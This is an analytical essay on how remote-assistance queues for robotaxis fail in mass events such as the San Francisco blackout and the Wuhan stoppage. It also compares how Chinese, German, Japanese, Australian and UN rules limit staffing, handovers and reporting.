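Suppose 300 cars request help at the same moment, all 70 agents are free, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. The first 70 cars get an agent at once, the next 70 after a minute, and so on. The last 20 wait four minutes for an agent and receive their answer after five. The average wait for an agent is 1 minute 40 seconds, but 230 of the 300 cars stand for at least two minutes, which counts as a stoppage under the CPUC's definition.

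Agents are rarely all free. If 50 of them are busy with ordinary work, as in the first example, the last of the 300 cars waits about four minutes for an agent. Meanwhile, ordinary requests queue behind the surge, and the backlog takes about 14 minutes to clear. If one pool of agents serves every city, a blackout in San Francisco can therefore delay a car in Phoenix.

A car that stops before asking for help blocks one lane but gives the agent time to think. When hundreds of cars stop, the waiting also creates new requests, which the description so far has left out. A robotaxi at the front of a lane holds up the robotaxis behind it, which may then send their own requests. Drivers at a jammed junction also stop taking turns, which gives the next ADS to arrive more reason to ask for confirmation.

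The table adds this effect to the illustration. It treats the queue as a smooth flow, with the agents clearing 70 requests a minute.

| Each waiting car causes a new request | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|
| Never | Gone after about 4 minutes |
| Every 10 minutes | Gone after about 6 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | Gone after about 10 minutes |
| Every 4 minutes | Grows, and doubles to 600 after about 11 minutes |

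The tipping point is 300 ÷ 70, or about 4.3 minutes. If waiting cars cause new requests more often than that, agents working at a steady pace fall further behind until few moving robotaxis are left to get stuck. If each request takes two minutes, the tipping point is 8.6 minutes, so an effect half as strong is enough to make the queue grow. Nobody has published the real rate for San Francisco, but the illustration shows how a short delay in answering can become a long one without any change in the number of dark signals.

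### Why the queue got out of hand

Waymo blames its confirmation checks. It had introduced them out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages, but it had not adapted them as the fleet grew. This explanation is plausible, but it accounts only for the number of requests, not for why the company let them build up for 55 minutes before suspending the service.

Koopman told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The company could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. On Waymo's timeline, that would have been at about 5 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the robotaxis began almost immediately, which would put the time to suspend the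 service much earlier.

Waymo's representatives gave two reasons for the delay. The company's protocol is to take passengers to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress, and the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Both are reasonable grounds for waiting in a short outage, but they suggest that nobody had set a limit on unanswered requests beyond which the service would stop, regardless of the forecast.

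In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published at Stanford, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a jam, an agent may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each vehicle as independent. Smith adds that a company that sorts and assigns requests badly can create delays that compound beyond those a shortage of agents would cause, as in the last row of the table. He offers this as speculation. A resident's description of five Waymo cars crowding one junction gives it some support, but only Waymo's records could confirm it.

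Several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and so the link to the agents. Waymo's account of a surge in requests makes this unlikely to be the main cause, because a surge can overload agents only if the requests reach them. Either way, remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know", as the law professor Matthew Wansley told the New York Times in a comment quoted by Axios. Waymo's cars don't need an agent to avoid a collision, but that evening many needed one to get out of a junction.

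Koopman's explanation seems the most useful of these to a company planning for the next event. Waymo can remove the checks at dark traffic signals, but the next surge in requests may have a different cause.

### A cloud failure in Wuhan, and other mass stoppages

Police in Wuhan, China, began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 about robotaxis stopped in the road (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's robotaxi service. More than 100 had stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026). The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

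Some passengers reached staff much more easily than others. One was told on screen to expect staff within five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who mentioned a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and it took more than 20 calls to the ordinary helpline to reach a person, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some people were in the cars for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

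ifeng's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which made the cars stop automatically in their lanes. This fits what the employee told the passenger, but it is not an official finding, and Baidu had not published a cause by early September. If this explanation is correct, extra agents would not have helped in Wuhan because they could not have reached the cars, whereas in San Francisco the agents were the bottleneck.

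Roadside crews then take over, and they are much slower. If ten crews each needed 20 minutes per car, including the drive, 100 cars would take them 3 hours 20 minutes. Baidu hasn't published its crew numbers, but at a rate like this a two-hour wait would be unsurprising.

Robotaxi service in Wuhan stopped for four months. Chinese authorities also suspended authorisations more widely and restored them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The Wuhan service returned in August in three districts, mostly on suburban roads with lighter traffic. Easier roads should reduce everyday requests for help and make a stopped car less of an obstacle, but they do not protect against a cloud failure, which stops cars regardless of traffic.

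San Francisco had another mass stoppage on the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes Waymo cars that stopped in lanes and junctions after a fireworks display, apparently because they ran out of charge in the gridlock. Waymo employees and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear the cars. More remote agents or a better network would probably not have helped, because remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery.

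*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes two older cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road. In 2024, several automated cars in Austin pulled over during severe weather, as their designers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. More agents would not necessarily have helped in Austin either, because the problem was where the cars had stopped.

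### Asking less and leaving early

Waymo's main remedy is to send agents fewer requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which prepares cars there for dark signals so that they request confirmation less often. In the illustration, cutting the requests from 300 to 60 would let 70 free agents answer all of them at once, which no realistic increase in staff would achieve.

Dropping the checks is risky because some may have been useful. A blackout leaves many pedestrians crossing at junctions without signals, and an agent may notice a person whom the ADS has misjudged. Waymo must know how often its agents told a car at a dark signal to wait, but it has not published the figure. If they almost never did, the company loses little by dropping the check. The remedy also works only for causes that somebody has foreseen, and it would not have moved any of the cars in Wuhan.

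Having vehicles leave the area early would help with more kinds of event. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. An alert based on the total number of unanswered requests would also cover surges with other causes.

But withdrawing the cars also takes agents' time, because the cars have to cross the same dark junctions to get out. If 400 cars each have five such junctions ahead of them and request a one-minute check at every one, they create 2,000 minutes of work, or about 29 minutes for each of the 70 agents. Once the queue has formed, it is therefore better to park the cars at the kerb and bring them in gradually, as Waymo did. Parked cars still need enough charge to reach the depot, and a depot without power cannot recharge them.

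Suspending a service early also strands people who were relying on it, perhaps to leave a dangerous area. Smith and Wansley argue that emergency planning must account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, as well as overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. In a blackout with no other danger, stopping new bookings at the first sign of a surge in requests for help while finishing current trips seems a fair compromise, but a fire or an earthquake might call for a different response.

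### Reserve staff

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its remote workforce quickly in an emergency. The company said that it already adjusts the number of agents to match demand and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. In iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, said the federal government should make sure that backup remote operations exist for a catastrophic failure.

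Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. In their model, each batch comes from a single car in difficulty, which sends the centre many simulated versions of what may happen next, and different people answer them. The mathematics also applies when many cars send one request each at the same time.

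They distinguish two targets, which are equivalent when requests arrive one at a time. A company can limit the chance that every agent is busy when a batch arrives, or the much greater chance that the batch is too large for the free agents. If 20 of 70 agents are busy and 60 requests arrive, 50 cars get an answer at once and ten have to wait, so the centre meets the first target but misses the second.

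Daw and colleagues also studied what happens when batch size and the number of agents grow in proportion. The workload per agent still jumps whenever a batch arrives, however large the centre becomes, whereas in an ordinary large pool the ups and downs average out. A company whose fleet doubles in a single city therefore cannot count on its size to absorb a blackout there, because the blackout may also produce twice as many requests.

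Starting on all 300 requests in the illustration within a minute would take 150 free agents. Keeping that many people waiting for an event that happens a few times a year would be expensive. On-call staff are cheaper, but if they need 15 minutes to log in, they miss a burst that lasts five minutes. They would have been useful in San Francisco, where requests had been above the usual level for almost an hour when Waymo suspended the service. Borrowing people from passenger support would not work, because the same event overloads that team too.

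### Which car to answer first

When there are too few agents, the order in which they answer requests matters. Waymo told the hearing, without giving details, that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems. First come, first served is a bad rule because it may send an agent to the third car in a line while the car at the front is still waiting. The third car cannot use the answer, and may need help again when it reaches the junction.

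Suppose the 300 cars stand in 60 lines of five. Seventy agents could answer all the leading cars immediately. If each answer also applied to the four cars behind, such as an instruction to treat the signal as a four-way stop, the surge would end in little more than a minute. This would work only if each ADS still checked for itself whether the way was clear, because a mistaken answer would reach five cars, whereas an agent's wrong "No" about the Austin school bus affected only the car that had requested help.

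A single robotaxi outside a fire station may matter more than a line of 20 in a side street, but the software can rank it correctly only if it has information about the fire station and the engine trying to leave. Some of this information can be mapped in advance. The rest has to come from dispatchers and crews on the street, so good triage depends on the telephone line they use to report it. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing.

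Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's testing sites, with city officials taking part. A drill could test the hotline and the agents' queue together. A dispatcher would report a blocked ambulance while several hundred simulated requests were waiting, and the organizers would time how long an agent took to connect to the car in its way. For the hotline call, a 2024 California law requires that first responders reach a human operator at the company within 30 seconds, starting on 1 July 2026.

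## How rules and standards limit routes, handovers and staffing

California's 30-second limit for answering calls is easy to check, because an inspector can call the number and time the answer. Few rules on remote operation are so precise. Governments have mainly tried to limit the operator's burden by capping the number of vehicles per person, prescribing what a vehicle must do before requesting help, or requiring proof that each service is safe on its own route.

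### Three vehicles per person in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a taxi company to replace on-board safety officers with remote ones if the ratio of officers to vehicles is "no less than 1:3", so each remote officer covers at most three vehicles. This applies only to fully autonomous taxis in designated areas, and the city government has to approve it. Buses must have a driver or safety officer on board, and in principle lorries must too.

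Read literally, the permission excludes today's robotaxis, which are level 4. China's national classification calls level 4 "highly" automated and reserves "fully" for level 5, at which a vehicle could drive anywhere. The guidelines still require an officer on board a highly automated taxi.

Yet WeRide reports 40 vehicles per operator in China and Pony.ai 20. The guidelines cover only vehicles that the industry authorities have admitted as products, and robotaxi companies may be working under separate permits for tests and demonstrations. In January 2025 the China Academy of Transportation Sciences wrote drafting notes for an industry association's standard on the work of remote safety officers in such demonstrations. The guidelines are also a trial version, and the American research centre that translated them in October 2025 had seen no final one.

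The cap makes more sense for some jobs than for others. The guidelines expect a safety officer to be able to take control in a critical situation, so a remote officer is a kind of remote safety driver and can't watch 40 cars. But a cap doesn't give the officer enough time to step in when a car makes a mistake at speed, and the Coventry participants intervened needlessly even with only three vehicles to watch.

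### What a German vehicle must do before it asks

German law calls the remote operator a technical supervisor and regulates the handover in more detail than the staffing. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires the vehicle to be able to drive without a supervisor permanently watching it. According to the explanatory memorandum, the supervisor must be ready at any time to respond to requests from the vehicle. The memorandum also allows one supervisor to cover several vehicles, without specifying how many, as long as the duties towards each are assured.

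Suppose a van blocks the lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line. Under the bill, the vehicle must first enter a minimal risk state, because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor releases one, the ADS carries it out. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

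The German bill's first definition of a minimal risk state did not clearly require a stop. A Bundestag committee rewrote it to mean a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The Library of Congress (2021), summarising the law as enacted, confirms that the vehicle must enter this state when it could continue only by breaking traffic law. In the case of the blocked lane, the vehicle must therefore stop before it sends a request to the remote operator.

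The bill is less strict about other difficulties. The vehicle may ask the supervisor for a manoeuvre if it leaves a "sufficient time reserve", but the bill does not say how many seconds that is. A manufacturer could argue that a few seconds are enough because Waymo's agents answer within seconds, while an inspector could cite the Karlsruhe participants, who needed about half a minute. This vagueness is the main weakness of the German approach, since the purpose of regulating the handover is to give the operator enough time.

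Treaty law did much to shape the supervisor's role. According to the memorandum, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 allows driverless vehicles if a person can deactivate them, from any distance. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises the 2021 rules as "no driver" and "no remote driving". Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance, and its draft, published by the European Commission (2024), does not change the rules for autonomous vehicles.

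### The supervisor's work after a stop

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that implements the German law, adds duties that affect staffing. Before ending a minimal risk state, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. This resembles the rule that might have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it applies to the supervisor, and the Cruise car moved off by itself.

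If the investigation adds two minutes to a request that would otherwise take one, the fan-out would fall from 60 vehicles to 20. At 67 per cent utilisation, a lone supervisor could cover 13 vehicles instead of 40, and the average wait would rise from two minutes to six. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, recommend automating most of this documentation, which would recover some of the time, though the supervisor would still have to think about the cause.

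Supervisors must also speak to the passengers after a stop, which takes time. If a storm stops ten shuttles at once and each conversation takes two minutes, as in the Eiheiji drill, a lone supervisor reaches the tenth after 18 minutes. This duty therefore limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, even though it doesn't specify a number, and a company might discover the limit only during a storm.

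If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using stored data. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, asks for a practical interpretation of the removal duty, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles. The request is reasonable because a crew cannot always arrive immediately. But an empty robotaxi has no driver to push it aside or put out a warning triangle, so the company should at least have to state how quickly a crew can arrive.

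### Approving one service at a time

A safety case for each service, which HF-IRADS called for in 2020, could take account of the route and the staff together. Japan's approval of the Eiheiji carts comes close to this. According to METI, the authorities approved the level 4 system on 30 March 2023. A local company, Machidukuri ZEN Connect, then applied to the prefecture's public safety commission, which approved the operation on 11 May.

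The approved plan fixes the route, the number of carts, their speed and the weather in which they may run, so it limits the operator's load without a general rule on ratios. Naming every stretch of road would be much harder for a robotaxi company that serves a whole city. The plan also requires that no emergency vehicle be on the route. An operator can respond to an ambulance but can't guarantee that none will appear, so this condition needs a procedure for when one does. METI's outline of the plan gives no time limit for the operator to respond to a cart.

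Germany also approves operating areas one by one. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operator company, submits a digital map and describes the purpose and conditions of the service. The state authority checks that the vehicle can drive there unaided, that the roads meet its technical needs, and that it will not considerably increase the normal danger of local traffic. The authority can order an expert report on the roads. For staffing, the application needs only some personal records and the keeper's declaration that the requirements are met. The authority must withdraw approval if the keeper can no longer guarantee that someone can deactivate the vehicles or authorise manoeuvres.

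The authority disregards unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure, when it judges whether an area is suitable. A company could argue that a blackout is unforeseeable, but that claim would be hard to defend after the San Francisco blackout.

The Chinese guidelines that set the cap of three also contain the fullest official list of what a company must show. Before service begins, the company must write a safety assurance plan that covers operating conditions, staffing, risks, control measures and emergency response. It must send the plan and a risk assessment to the local transport, traffic police and emergency authorities. It must also hold regular drills and suspend the service if it can't guarantee safety. These requirements are much closer than the cap to what the evidence on workload calls for. However, the company organises the expert review of its own plan, so how well the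 requirements work depends on how critically the authorities read the plan.

### Australia's proposals

The National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), an Australian consultation paper, proposes a general duty instead of a cap. The company responsible for the ADS would have to ensure the safety of remote operation "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if it hired another company to do the work. Its safety management system would set out the network connection needed, the limits of remote operation, how the company would manage staff, and what happens if the remote centre fails. The company would also record data on remote operation and report systemic problems.

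The commission also considered certifying a separate remote operations company, which could serve the same kind of vehicle in several regions. It warned that this could make it less clear who is responsible and suggested it might be unnecessary while the market is still new.

Remote operators would have a personal duty to take care and follow the company's reasonable directions. This is fair for someone who ignores training or works while drunk, but much less fair for someone who makes a mistake because the company assigned them too many vehicles. A regulator would therefore need to examine the staffing before blaming the operator.

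The new measures would apply to remote driving and remote assistance but not to remote monitoring, which the commission leaves to be covered by other safety duties. That seems a mistake where a service relies on someone to notice problems, because quiet shifts reduce attention most when the task is monitoring.

The commission also proposed that remote operators work from Australia, because it feared longer network delays and difficulty enforcing the law abroad. Enforcement is the stronger reason, at least for assistance to a stationary car, because an Australian inspector has few powers in a control room overseas.

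### Standards and undefined words

A general duty is easier to enforce when a technical standard describes good practice. For example, ISO 7856 covers slow vehicles on predefined routes and allows remote driving only in very limited conditions. According to the scope published by BSI, it specifies when remote monitoring, assistance and driving need to be activated, and sets performance requirements and test procedures.

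The limits on remote driving suit a service like Eiheiji's. But the standard does not cover daily start-up and shutdown, or strategic functions, which are decisions about where and when to travel. Its scope also doesn't mention how many vehicles one person may support. Scheduled departures make up most of the operator's contact with the carts at Eiheiji, so a company could meet the standard there without examining much of the operator's working day.

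The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a 2026 working paper. The paper proposes that GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in a second version of the regulation and state which of them the regulation covers. It offers definitions developed with ISO 26361 for a meeting in July 2026.

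A second paper, summarised on the document page for UNECE's guidance, proposes a statement that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to differ. This would replace a note that the experts had not agreed on definitions. Both terms would cover cases in which the ADS continues to do all of the driving but needs support for tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or a way round an obstacle. "Remote intervention" would therefore exclude remote driving, although many readers would assume it was included.

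If a rule requires a test of "remote intervention" and one country defines that term to include steering, a company whose remote staff only give advice could fail there and pass elsewhere. ISO 7856 adds to the difficulty because its definition of "remote support" includes temporary driving.

Both UN papers are proposals to an informal group of experts, whose work does not bind governments, and the summaries record no decision on either. The guidance paper describes ISO/PAS 26361 as upcoming. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Shared definitions have been proposed, but a regulator who writes a rule now should define each remote task in the rule itself.

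### A rate that companies keep secret

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office asked each of the seven companies 14 questions. Its report calls for clear safety benchmarks but does not propose any. It also argues that a car with nobody on board needs stricter safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel.

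The companies gave commercial reasons for not disclosing how often people intervene. TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage* reports that Waymo and May Mobility called the rate "confidential business information". It also says that Tesla left the question out of its reply, but Futurism quotes Tesla's letter as saying that disclosure would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, offered a different explanation, that the figures would show how limited the systems are.

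The commercial argument has some merit. A rival who knew how many requests a company's cars send per mile, and how long each takes, could estimate the company's labour costs and the quality of its software. A published rate could also mislead, because Waymo's cars send many requests early and then resolve the problem themselves. If the public treated every request as a failure, companies would have a reason to make their vehicles send fewer, even when they should send one.

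But companies already report disengagements to California, and WeRide discussed its staffing ratio with investors. A company can also give a figure to a regulator without giving it to its rivals. The German bill requires the keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the network delay and the commands sent to the vehicle, and to pass them to the authorities on request. Under the ordinance, the authorities may use the stored data only to check that the company meets the terms of its approval. In China, a vehicle must keep a record of the 90 seconds before an accident, including any remote commands.

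The German arrangement addresses the trade-secret objection well, but it gives the public no way to compare companies. A regulator should therefore at least publish waiting times and serious errors, which reveal less about the software.

### For and against a fixed cap

A cap on vehicles per operator is attractive because it is simple to check. An inspector can count the people at their desks and the vehicles on the road without access to confidential data. A cap also limits how far a company can cut staff to save money. Each extra vehicle per person saves wages immediately, while the harm from slow responses may appear only in a rare emergency, so a company under financial pressure may well stretch its staff too far.

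A low cap also provides a reserve for emergencies. With three cars per agent, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have 1,000 agents on duty instead of 70. If 300 cars needed help at once, as in the earlier illustration, agents could respond to all of them immediately. But if it takes four employees to cover each desk day and night, as in Aurora's shift pattern, Waymo would need 4,000 agents, more than it has cars, and most of them would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

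The main objection is that an operator can easily handle a number of vehicles on one route that would be impossible to handle on another. The table shows roughly what share of one operator's time requests would take up. A figure above 100 per cent means one person could not do the work.

| Requests from each vehicle | 3 vehicles | 10 vehicles | 40 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour, 1 minute each | 5% | 17% | 67% |
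| Two an hour, 2 minutes each | 20% | 67% | 267% |
| Four an hour, 4 minutes each | 80% | 267% | 1,067% |

With a cap of three vehicles per operator, the operator on the easiest route is idle for 95 per cent of the shift, while the one on the hardest route has little time left to deal with a collision. With a cap of ten, the operator on the easiest route could cope comfortably, but a company on the hardest route could obey the cap and still leave requests unanswered for hours.

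Estimates of how many vehicles one person can oversee also differ widely. Schwindt and colleagues cite Goodall's calculation that fewer than 400 people in control centres could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers. At ten vehicles per person, the ratio Ottopia and Einride proposed, the same fleet would require 390,000 people. Both figures depend on what help the vehicles need from a person, so neither could serve as a general legal limit.

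Schwindt and colleagues also expect some remote operators to work for a service provider and help several companies' fleets on demand. A cap would then need a rule for counting shared operators, because each company might otherwise count the same person as its own.

A cap on vehicles per operator is defensible where operators watch vehicles continuously, because every vehicle takes up attention. It is also reasonable for a new service with no record of requests for help. Once the service has a record, the regulator should use it to raise or lower the cap for that route. A permanent national cap would be hard to justify for operators who only answer requests.

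### Request rates and waiting times

A regulator who wants to adjust staffing to the route needs to know how many requests for help each vehicle makes per hour of driving and how long each one takes. If the request rate doubles when a service expands into a new district, the old staffing plan no longer applies. The regulator should compare the rate with the number of collisions and long stops, since a company can lower the rate by setting its vehicles to request help too rarely.

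Waiting time is closer to what matters on the street, and a single limit on it could be used for different services. Suppose operators had to accept 95 per cent of requests within 30 seconds. Under the simple queueing assumptions used earlier, this limit would allow about the following numbers of vehicles.

| Requests from each vehicle | One operator alone | Ten operators sharing all requests |
|---|---|---|
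| One an hour, 1 minute each | 5 vehicles | Just over 40 per operator |
| Two an hour, 2 minutes each | 2 vehicles | About 10 per operator |

The same rule produces ratios from 2 to more than 40 vehicles per person. It would limit a small shuttle service to a few vehicles per person and let a large robotaxi company keep roughly the ratio that Waymo has now, provided the requests are short and rare. A cap between these figures would be too loose for the shuttle service or too strict for the robotaxi company.

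Thirty seconds is only an example, and the limit should depend on where vehicles are likely to stop. The regulator would also have to measure the time until the vehicle receives a usable answer. Otherwise an operator could accept every request immediately and then leave the vehicles waiting.

### Errors and surges

Pressure to answer quickly may cause more wrong answers, so a rule that limits waiting time should also require a check on accuracy. Inspectors could review a random sample of recorded requests. Serious errors are probably rare, so the sample would have to be large. An inspector who finds no errors in 3,000 answers can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below one in a thousand. A large robotaxi company might produce that many answers in a day, but a shuttle service with five requests a week would need more than 11 years.

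Small services therefore need tests with recorded or simulated scenes. The German ordinance already requires people who assist the technical supervisor to complete annual training, which ends in a practical test with simulated faults. Test requests mixed into an ordinary shift would reveal more, because the operator would not know which requests were tests. They should include scenes in which the obvious answer is wrong, and must never delay help for a real vehicle.

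None of this would show how a service copes when hundreds of vehicles request help at once. The regulator could require a disaster drill like the one Koopman suggests as a condition of approval. The drill would simulate a request from every vehicle the company might have in one district at the busiest hour. The company would set its limit on unanswered requests in advance, and the drill would show whether the staff on duty suspend the service when unanswered requests reach that limit. Australia's commission lists power cuts, fires and storms among the threats to remote operation, so at least one drill should begin with the control room losing power.
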